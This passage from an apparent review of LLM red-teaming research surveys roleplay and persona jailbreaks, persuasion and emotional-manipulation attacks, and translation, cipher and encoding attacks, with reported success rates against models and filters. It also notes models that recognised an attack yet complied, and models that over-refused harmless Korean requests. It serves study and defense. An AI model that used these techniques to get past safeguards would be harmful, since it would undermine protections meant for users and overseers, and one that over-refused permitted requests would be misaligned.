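One argument is that people draw on their own experience when they invent attacks, so a group with similar backgrounds will miss what outsiders would notice. Earlier red teams were mostly white and heterosexual, and men often outnumbered women. STAR partly tested this idea by having members of a demographic group carry out half of the attacks aimed at that group and outsiders carry out the other half. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between members' and outsiders' success rates. They did not compare the techniques used, so testers with different backgrounds may still choose different attacks.

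### Fixation on a method that worked

Even a tester with plenty of time and skill may overlook an alternative because an earlier solution comes to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) by asking people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, one gets 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

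127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100.

After several problems with this solution, participants had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practiced method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most people who had practiced the long method kept using it, while people without the practice usually found the short one. Luchins also asked participants to get 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, which the long method cannot do. Many of those who had practiced it failed, although the answer is 28 − 3.

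People can also become fixated on someone else's solution. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers engineering problems and showed some an example solution first. Those who saw the example produced about as many designs as the others, but more of their designs shared its features, including its faults. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. The example had both, and people who saw it were more likely to include them despite the instructions.

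A tester whose persona prompt worked yesterday resembles Luchins's practiced participants, and a tester who begins by reading a famous jailbreak resembles the designers who saw the example. But neither experiment involved red-teamers, and neither Inie and colleagues nor Weidinger and colleagues designed their studies to detect fixation. The case for fixation in red-teaming therefore rests on analogy, and the analogy is imperfect because the short solution to a jar problem is certain to work, whereas an untried jailbreak may fail.

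An adaptation of Luchins's design could test for fixation directly. Researchers would let a random half of the testers succeed with a persona, then give everyone a model on which personas fail but another simple technique works. If the testers who had succeeded with the persona took longer to find the other technique, that would be evidence of fixation.

### The emotional cost of an attack

Testers may also avoid a technique because using it feels bad. Pendse and colleagues quote a *Boston Globe* account by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who described a violent image from their red-teaming that they expected to remember for far too long and wrote that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues also cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (lasting guilt or shame from acting against one's values) among red-teamers.

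People can still feel this discomfort when they know the target is a machine. In an experiment by Slater and colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues describe, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They showed signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. Someone who invents a dying relative to pressure a chatbot could plausibly feel a similar but milder unease.

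Still, this is weak evidence that testers neglect emotional manipulation in particular. The accounts describe distress at violent content and at playing a malicious person, both of which are common in roleplay. If distress decided what testers tried, we would expect them to avoid roleplay, yet it is among the attacks people use most. Reactions also vary, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study generally felt positive about the task. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work.

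*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends that teams provide mental health support and let testers step away when they need to. STAR included rest breaks and the option to decline. These protections could leave gaps in coverage if many testers decline the same kind of attack. Organizers can note which attacks testers decline and cover them another way, without pressing anyone to continue.

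### When repetition makes sense

Repetition can also be rational, depending on the tester's goal. Suppose a familiar attack succeeds on 15% of attempts, while an untried technique has a 10% chance of succeeding half the time and a 90% chance of never working. The untried technique's expected success rate on the first try is only 5%.

If the tester needs just one success to show that the model can be broken, the familiar attack is always the better choice. Each attempt with it has a 15% chance of success. The new technique's estimated chance starts at 5% and falls after every failure. If it does succeed, the tester can stop, and so has no further use for learning that it works well.

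A tester who wants as many successes as possible has some reason to experiment, because a good new technique can be used again. With n attempts left, staying with the familiar attack gives 0.15n successes on average. Trying the new technique once, and keeping it only if it succeeds, gives

0.05 × [1 + 0.5(n − 1)] + 0.95 × 0.15(n − 1).

The second figure is larger only when at least seven attempts remain. The Sapienza students averaged about three adversarial prompts per conversation but had about 28 conversations each. With numbers like those in the example, a student should repeat what works if only the current conversation matters, but experiment early if the whole session does.

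Familiar attacks have other uses. Real attackers also copy what they find online, so a widely shared jailbreak may be a more likely threat than an ingenious new one. Running old attacks against an updated model shows whether the developer's fixes have held. Repeating a prompt shows how often it succeeds. Inie and colleagues interviewed a participant who described people regenerating the answer 100 times and counting the failures.

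When the goal is to map a model's weaknesses, most of this repetition is wasted. In the example, 20 attempts with the familiar attack would produce three successes on average and reveal nothing about the new technique. If the new technique is good, five attempts would almost certainly show it, since the chance of five failures in a row is only about 3%. A tester who is paid for each success, or whose task ends after the first one, has little reason to make those five attempts when time is short, even though they are what the developer most needs.

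## Roleplay and emotional manipulation

Testers repeat roleplay more than any other family. Emotional manipulation is harder to count, partly because testers often put the emotional appeal inside a story, so one prompt belongs to both families.

### Three forms of roleplay

Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish between an assigned persona, a fictional scene and a claimed benign purpose. The model that must not reveal how a film ends is again a useful example.

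To assign a persona, the tester tells the model to play a character, such as a cinema usher who gives away the ending of every film. Staying in character is an instruction like any other, and the model has to break character to refuse.

The model can remain an ordinary writing assistant when it writes a fictional scene. For example, a tester might ask for a story in which two friends argue about how a film ends. After a page of dialogue, the most likely next line mentions the ending, and a refusal would be an odd way to continue. A rule against all such stories would be too broad, because some would be about invented films. But a conversation about a real film's ending spoils it as thoroughly as a direct answer would, so the model has to judge whether what the characters say would be usable outside the story.

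A tester can claim a benign purpose without using fiction, by saying that the ending is for academic research or a controlled experiment. The model is still an assistant answering a question, but the stated purpose makes the answer look less harmful, and the model usually can't verify that purpose.

Researchers disagree about how to classify false purposes and credentials. Giarrusso and colleagues count benign framing as roleplay, while Mustafa and colleagues give expert impersonation its own category. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats misrepresentation as a kind of persuasion, with the example of a user who falsely claims to be a forensic scientist. A success rate for "roleplay" may therefore include such pretexts in one study and exclude them in another.

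### The Assistant Axis

Wei and colleagues could only infer from models' outputs why persona prompts work. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, with five instructions for playing each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged their activations. They also averaged the activations for answers the model gave as its ordinary self, the helpful "Assistant" that developers train it to be.

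In all three models, roles differed mainly along a spectrum from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant, with the ordinary Assistant close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the Assistant minus the average activation over all fully played roles. A model's position on this axis measures how far it has moved from its default character.

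They then tried 1,100 persona jailbreaks from an existing dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. Depending on the model, the share of questions that got harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% without the persona to 65.3–88.5% with it. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

When the researchers pushed the activations toward the Assistant end, harmful answers became much rarer. The models seldom refused outright and usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Pushing the activations the other way made harmful answers slightly more common. Because this experiment changed the activations directly, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

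Distance from the Assistant only partly explains harmful answers. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The model's position after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

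The researchers also tested a defense, activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays too far. At each chosen layer of the model, it applies

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. An activation at position 2 moves up to 5, because min(2 − 5, 0) is −3 and subtracting −3v adds three units. An activation at position 7 stays where it is.

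Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's average position. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

A 60% cut from starting rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed set, so nobody was adjusting the attacks to get around the cap.

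### What counts as emotional manipulation

Emotional manipulation pressures the model through distress, flattery, guilt, urgency or threats. The table gives a harmless example of each and the nearest match in Zeng and colleagues' list of persuasion techniques.

| Form | What the user adds when asking for the film's ending | Nearest technique in the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | The user is grieving and needs to know | Negative emotional appeal |
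| Flattery | No other assistant explains films so well | Complimenting |
| Guilt | The last refusal ruined the user's evening | No close match |
| Urgency | The user's phone is about to die | Time pressure |
| Threat | The user will have the assistant shut down | Threats |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines several of these tactics for the opposite case, in which an AI manipulates a person. Its definition of a guilt appeal includes making someone feel that failing to act is harmful. This also describes an attack on a model's refusal quite well, since refusing is a failure to act.

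Persuasion is broader than emotional pressure and includes appeals to authority and evidence. A user who says that a film professor approved the question, or that the studio has already published the ending, offers a reason to think that answering is acceptable. Emotional pressure mostly makes refusing seem harmful without offering such a reason. The distinction is less clear when the emotion conveys relevant information. A parent who writes in a panic that a child has swallowed some medicine has given a good reason to help, so developers cannot simply train models to disregard distress.

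*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) proposes that guilt, threats and emotional blackmail work by making compliance look like the way to reduce harm. The model's training to avoid harm would then favor answering. *Moral Combat* (2026) tests a related idea by presenting a harmful request as a moral duty or grounding it in historical cases that people once justified. Both methods raised jailbreak success, although they appeal to values more than to feelings.

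Distress may also weaken safeguards as a persona does, by moving the model away from its default Assistant character. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four topics and tracked the models' positions on the Assistant Axis. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it, even without an assigned role. Messages disclosing emotional vulnerability were among those that moved them most. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far while talking with a simulated user in distress that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, which capping mitigated. These conversations show that emotional content can cause drift, but the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak the models.

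### Forty persuasion techniques on 2023 models

Zeng and colleagues took a list of 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from social science. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request with a named technique, then used it to attack the ordinary GPT-3.5. It rewrote each of 42 harmful requests, spread over 14 categories, 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 prompts in all. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

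GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats were generally less effective. The success of negative emotional appeals varied by topic, and was higher for political campaigning than for the unauthorized practice of law. But each category contained only three requests, so a difference between two categories may reflect the particular requests rather than the topic.

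The best-known result is an attack success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It comes from a second experiment with 50 requests, in which the program ran through all 40 techniques up to ten times, for a maximum of 400 attempts per request, and stopped at the first success. Some form of persuasion usually worked eventually, but the result cannot be credited to emotion because any of the techniques could have produced the success. Three rounds of the same attack on two early Claude models produced no successes.

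In one published example, rewriting a prompt as a negative emotional appeal also changed the request from instructions to a high-level explanation. The answer still received the top harm score, but part of the appeal's apparent effect may have come from asking for less.

### Persuasion with matched controls

A fairer test compares the persuasive prompt with one that differs only in the persuasive element. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues wrote such pairs, matched on length, tone and context, for seven principles of persuasion. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described these principles, was one of the researchers. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, and ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version (control or persuasive), 28,000 in total. The model complied in 33.3%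 of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These smaller models come from three developers, and all can reason in writing before they answer. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. Persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows compliance with the control prompt, then with the persuasive one.

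| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three newer models, drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A famous expert | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A larger favor from the user | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
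| Scarcity | A deadline | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A sign that the request is common | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

The principles of liking and scarcity, which cover flattery and urgency, come closest to emotional manipulation. Both had a clear effect on GPT-4o mini, except where the control prompt already succeeded almost every time. On the newer models, flattery added seven percentage points and a deadline added nine, compared with 36 for commitment. The models' written reasoning sometimes described the flattery as an attempt to win them over. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these numbers, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

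Even the urgency result is not quite a test of emotion, because the prompt in the 2026 experiment imitated a message between two computer programs and portrayed no one as upset. The persuasive version added a countdown to a restart. Neither experiment tested distress, guilt or threats.

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini complied with the same drug request anywhere from 0.7% to 99.9% of the time, depending only on which control wording they used. The text surrounding the request could therefore matter more than most of the persuasive elements did. Anyone who compared flattery with a plain request, without a matched control, could easily have mistaken an effect of the surrounding text for an effect of flattery.

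For the 2026 experiment, the researchers picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the average gain of 16 points is weak evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

### One technique, opposite effects

Larger models do not all respond to persuasion in the same direction. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique in which someone makes an excessive request, gets refused and then asks for less. Psychologists still dispute why it works on people, and one proposed explanation is guilt over the first refusal.

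Jordan gave nine models 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which institution deserves a particular criticism. The models answered each question ten times on its own and ten times after refusing a more extreme version.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing more | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
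| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

Three other Claude models also became more compliant, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. The results for Haiku 4.5 show that a model can be open to one persuasion technique and become more guarded under another, since all seven of Cialdini's principles had raised its compliance in the other study.

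The gains did not carry over to requests that the models had refused on public safety benchmarks, where no model became significantly more compliant and Opus 5 became less compliant. Jordan traced the difference to the output requested, which was a judgment in the constructed questions and something usable, such as instructions or code, in the refused benchmark requests. When Jordan rewrote 265 of the benchmark requests as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them. This makes it more plausible that softening the request contributed to the success of the example from Zeng and colleagues.

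### Does emotion add anything to the story?

Many famous emotional jailbreaks are also roleplay. In the "grandma exploit" of 2023, users asked a chatbot to speak as a late grandmother who used to talk about a forbidden subject. Zeng and colleagues cite it as an emotional appeal, but it also assigns a persona and sets a scene. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that emotional roleplay, persona appeals and similar techniques succeeded in 4.9% of trials, against 2.7% for encodings. The paper groups emotion and persona together, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

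To separate them, researchers would have to vary the story and the emotion independently while asking for the same thing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) takes a step in this direction by treating a prompt as a goal plus a framing, so that the framing can change while the goal stays fixed. The framing would then have to be split again. In the film example, the story could be that the user's grandmother always told film endings at bedtime. The emotional version adds that she died last week, and the neutral version adds that she moved house last week. Two further prompts leave out the bedtime story and keep only the news about her. Invented results might look like this:

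| | Neutral | Emotional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No story | 5% | 9% |
| Story | 40% | 42% |

Here the emotional story succeeds 42% of the time. The other three cells show that the story adds at least 33 points and the grief at most four. A tester who tried only the emotional story might mistakenly conclude that grief is a powerful attack.

A fifth prompt could make the user upset about something unrelated to the film. If it worked as well as the prompt with relevant grief, the emotional tone would be responsible. If not, the grief was probably serving as a reason to answer. Tone alone could matter, since *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) finds that emotional context with no hostile purpose can alter AI agents' decisions. The choice of emotion probably matters too. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), a program that picked an emotion to suit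 each input produced more reliable gains than prompts with no emotion or the average of fixed emotional prompts. Those gains do not concern jailbreaks, but they suggest that a single emotional wording would be a poor test of the family.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 45%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 1,500 independent conversations per version. Repeating a few requests many times would not be enough. Jordan found that precision depended mainly on the number of different questions, because the effect varied widely between them.

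The closest existing comparison is the unity test from 2026. In the published example, a woman approaches the model in a short scene and asks about the substance. She is a stranger in the control and the model's sister in the persuasive version. Across the three models and six substances, unity raised compliance from 23% to 45%. The test varied a family tie rather than distress, but it shows that changing a personal detail in an otherwise identical story can raise compliance considerably.

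### Where current models stand

Persona attacks have had their highest success rates on open models that are no longer near the frontier. These include the three models that Lu and colleagues tested and Meta's Llama Scout, released in April 2025. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that an automated attacker succeeded on Llama Scout every time with persona-based framings and 75% of the time with a common text encoding. The article cautions that results on a mid-size open model are limited evidence about frontier systems.

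Commercial models seem to resist some forms of roleplay better than others. Mustafa and colleagues found that by mid-2025 the most recent models mostly refused requests from users claiming to be experts. Fictional scenes still worked in some cases, even though developers appeared to have made significant fixes. These case studies used only a few prompts, so they show that such attacks remained possible but not how often they would succeed. The results are consistent with the difficulty of telling harmless fiction from fiction with usable content, which a model cannot solve by refusing all stories.

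The best controlled measurements of emotional manipulation are the small gains from flattery and deadlines on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These gains may not hold for the same developers' larger models, since Jordan found that Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 reacted in opposite ways to the same technique. An earlier model's resistance doesn't reliably predict a later model's either. Three rounds of persuasion failed on two Claude models in 2023, but each of Cialdini's principles made Haiku 4.5 more compliant. Those two studies used different requests and different standards of success.

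## Translation and obfuscation

A tester can keep the meaning of a request and change only how it is written, without adding a persona or a plea. For example, the tester can ask "How does the film end?" in Welsh, in Morse code, or with the telltale words split up.

### Disguises that a model can read

Translation or obfuscation works when the model understands the altered text but its safeguards do not recognize the request. Wei and colleagues called this weakness mismatched generalization. Filters outside the model can have it too. A filter trained mostly on plain English may let an encoded request through to the model, which may then decode and answer it.

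A disguise can therefore be too light or too heavy. Safeguards see through a light one, and a heavy one leaves the model with text it cannot understand. The chance of success is the chance that the model understands the request, multiplied by the chance that it then gives a harmful answer. These figures are invented:

| Disguise | Model understands | Answers if it understands | Attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
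| Light | 99% | 2% | 2% |
| Medium | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Heavy | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Suppose a newer model understands the heavy disguise 80% of the time. If its safeguards have not improved, that disguise now succeeds 72% of the time. Safety training lowers the success rate by teaching the model to refuse requests in forms that used to get through. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, even with the same prompts.

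Gaps in safety training may only partly explain why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. A jailbreak's success on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless text. After the researchers trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text.

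The two explanations are hard to separate, because models that represent text alike can probably also decode the same disguises and have similar gaps. Angell and colleagues pooled all 33 strategies, so their result may apply less to disguises than to other attacks. If the problem is only missing training data, developers can add more languages and encodings, but a deeper cause would require safeguards outside the model, which the researchers recommend.

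### Low-resource languages

Models learn from far less text in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up about 0.01%, and isiXhosa makes up less than 0.001%.

In 2023, translating a request into a low-resource language was often enough to jailbreak a leading model. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Yong, Menghini and Bach reached a 79% success rate on GPT-4 with low-resource languages and less than 15% with high-resource ones. The same year, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated by hand from English into nine other languages. Requests in low-resource languages produced unsafe answers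 about three times as often as those in high-resource ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a later multilingual benchmark.

Translation alone has since become much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski tried 47 MultiJail requests in four African languages on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Deng and colleagues had measured 83.49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili, but a figure that high may come from their tests that combined translation with a malicious instruction, in which case the comparison overstates the progress. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model in the newer test, but with so few requests, the differences between languages could be due to chance.

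The gap has not closed everywhere. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites IndicJR, a 2026 test in 12 Indic languages, in which models were consistently less safe in languages with less training data. Models refused more often when prompts demanded a fixed output format, but this did not prevent jailbreaks, so counting only refusals could have falsely suggested that safety had improved.

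Translation can even weaken an attack. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had native Korean speakers translate English prompts that already contained personas, fiction, disguises or emotional appeals. Three models judged the answers, which received harm scores from 0 to 100. On the 565 tasks without ties to a particular country, the 14 models tested scored about 10 points lower on average in Korean than in English.

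The researchers then removed the jailbreak techniques and made the requests directly. On average, open models complied 6.0 percentage points more often in Korean than in English, while closed models complied 4.5 points less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that red-teamers had refined the original prompts against models in English, and that translation lost some of what made the wording effective. The closed models also seemed more cautious overall in Korean. Some of this caution extended to harmless requests, which they refused up to about twice as often in Korean. If a polished English jailbreak fails after translation, the failure may show only that the prompt translates badly.

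Lee and colleagues examined tasks that a model handled safely in one version and unsafely in another. In roughly a third of the cases with visible reasoning, the model identified the attack tactic but complied anyway.

For low-resource languages, a bad translation can obscure a request so much that the model no longer understands it. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 multi-turn conversations that had jailbroken models in English and replayed them in machine translation. The average success rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Kiswahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. The last two had the worst translations and drew more irrelevant or nonsensical replies, so their lower rates probably reflect confusion more than safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the same point about open-ended safety tests in general, which can count basic grammatical failure as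 safe behavior.

When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, average success rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Most of the gain may have come from the speakers adapting to the model's replies, which was impossible in the replayed conversations. Marx and Dunaiski credit the better translations, but success in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15.3 points, more than in isiZulu (12.7) or isiXhosa (12.3).

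### Mixed languages and unfamiliar scripts

An attacker can also switch languages within a single prompt. Marx and Dunaiski describe an attack by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) that surrounds a harmful question in one low-resource language with harmless questions in others. It succeeded 50% of the time on leading models of that period. Song and colleagues (2024) mixed several languages within the request and got harmful answers 67.23% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 40.34% from GPT-4. A safeguard that works well in each language separately may still fail on a mixture, so testing languages one at a time does not cover this technique.

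Transliteration keeps the language but changes the script, such as writing Arabic in Latin letters. Giarrusso and colleagues group it with low-resource languages and text encodings, and cite work by Al Ghanim and colleagues (2024) on jailbreaking models with transliteration. Many Arabic speakers text this way, so a model may have learned to read it from the web. If the developer's safety data contains only standard Arabic script, the model may be less cautious with Arabic in Latin letters.

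### Altered text, encodings and ciphers

Misspellings and swapped characters leave a request readable to a person but may get it past a filter that looks for particular words. Splitting breaks a word or request into pieces that look harmless until the model joins them. Rewording replaces revealing words with innocent-looking synonyms. An encoding such as Morse code rewrites text by a public rule, while a cipher uses a rule that the reader has to know or work out.

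In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks on models from 2023 and 2024. Their test included four kinds of obfuscation, including translation into Zulu, and the three most popular human-written prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website. They used 160 questions that break the usage policy of at least one large provider, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They also tested the attacks against eight defenses, separately and combined. The table shows the share of questions on which an attack succeeded, averaged over nine models, for three of the defenses and all eight combined. Prompt Guard is a classifier that detects jailbreak prompts, a perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and Llama Guard 3 is a model that detects harmful content.

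| Attack | No added defense | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three human-written prompts | 43–62% | 0% | 43–62% | 6–33% | 0% |
| Common text encoding | 16% | 16% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Encoding plus instructions about the reply | 28% | 28% | 28% | 15% | 6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 63% | 41% | 36% |

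Without added defenses, the human-written prompts succeeded more often than every obfuscation except synonyms, and so did plain requests, which succeeded 42% of the time. The question set explains part of this, because disguising a question the model would have answered anyway can only make it harder to understand. Models answered 94% of the plain questions in the category on disclosing AI use, but only 3% of those about illegal activities.

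The averages also combine models that could understand obfuscated requests with models that could not. Translation into Zulu succeeded on 76% of the questions with GPT-4 and on 1% with PaLM 2, an older Google model. The text encoding succeeded on 49% and 1%, respectively. On GPT-4, all four obfuscations succeeded more often than plain requests, which succeeded 38% of the time.

Each defense caught the kind of text it targets. Prompt Guard stopped all three human-written prompts, whose fixed wording is easy to learn, but almost none of the obfuscated ones. The perplexity filter stopped most of the Zulu prompts, and would presumably block many harmless questions in Zulu too. Llama Guard 3 caught most of the encoded requests. A developer who tested Prompt Guard only against popular personas would have seen perfect results, without learning that it missed nearly all the encoded and translated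 attacks.

With all eight defenses running, only the synonym attack kept much of its effectiveness. Its 36% success rate was the highest among the 16 attacks for which Chu and colleagues report results under the defenses, probably because synonyms look like ordinary English, which every model can process and which gives a filter little unusual text to detect. The failure of the human-written prompts is weaker evidence about roleplay in general, because those prompts were famous and never changed. A tester who wrote a new persona might have got past the same filters.

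### What stronger models change

Models that reason in writing before they answer are better at resisting cipher attacks. *MetaCipher* (2025) tested 21 ciphers on 12 models. The probability that at least one cipher worked was above 93% for every model without such reasoning and 45% for the most robust reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proposed explanation is that a reasoning model first decodes the request into plain text, which safety training covers, and then refuses it.

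Together, the 21 ciphers can reach a success rate of 45% even if each one rarely works. If their chances of success were equal and independent, each would need to succeed only about 3% of the time. A team that tried two of them would most likely see both fail and might wrongly conclude that the model resists ciphers.

More capable models can also read more heavily obfuscated text. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an invented cipher from prompts alone, and that their safeguards weaken or fail when they communicate in it. Earlier attacks of this kind required training the model on the cipher first. Developers can include known encodings in safety training, but not every cipher that someone might invent.

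Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much competence a model loses when it works through a jailbreak. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, selected 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 use ciphers. The others rely on methods such as roleplay, prompt injection and computer-found strings. They put harmless multiple-choice biology questions through each jailbreak and calculated the relative loss:

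(accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak.

Losses here are percentages of a model's original performance, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a 25% loss, or 20 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models tested, lost 33.1% on average (20.4 points), while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result on each set of questions, so these losses are closer to what a persistent attacker would face than to those from a first attempt.

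Much of the difference comes from whether a model can decode the cipher. In a set of transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, successful decoding had a 0.79 correlation with performance, and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Losses from roleplay and prompt injection were already small on the mid-sized models, while losses from complex ciphers shrank more gradually.

However, a model that can decode a question may still answer it badly, especially if the question is difficult. Across all models, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

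These losses were measured on harmless questions, which the models had little reason to refuse, so they do not measure how often the jailbreaks succeed. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail to get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifier, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third.

The 19 ciphers also do not show that experts choose ciphers two thirds of the time, because Zhu and colleagues picked the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques and did not record how often people tried each one. Many contributors were also attacking filters that inspect text, which gave them a reason to disguise it, as the LLMail-Inject contestants did. Still, 14 of the 19 ciphers came from bug-bounty hunters or red-teaming organizations, so experienced testers do use ciphers, including some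 far more elaborate than a common text encoding.

### Why testers may miss these attacks

A tester can improvise a persona in their own language, but may need to know a second language or use software to translate or encode a request. This may be one reason novices seldom use obfuscation.

A monolingual tester cannot write the translated request or judge the reply. Machine translation helps with both, but it works worst in the languages where models have had the least training. Hiring one native speaker may not be enough. In the conversations that Marx and Dunaiski collected, the success rates of three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%. Automated judges are also less accurate in some languages. The panel of models that Lee and colleagues found most accurate on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts and 0.75 on the version written in Korean with Korean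 settings.

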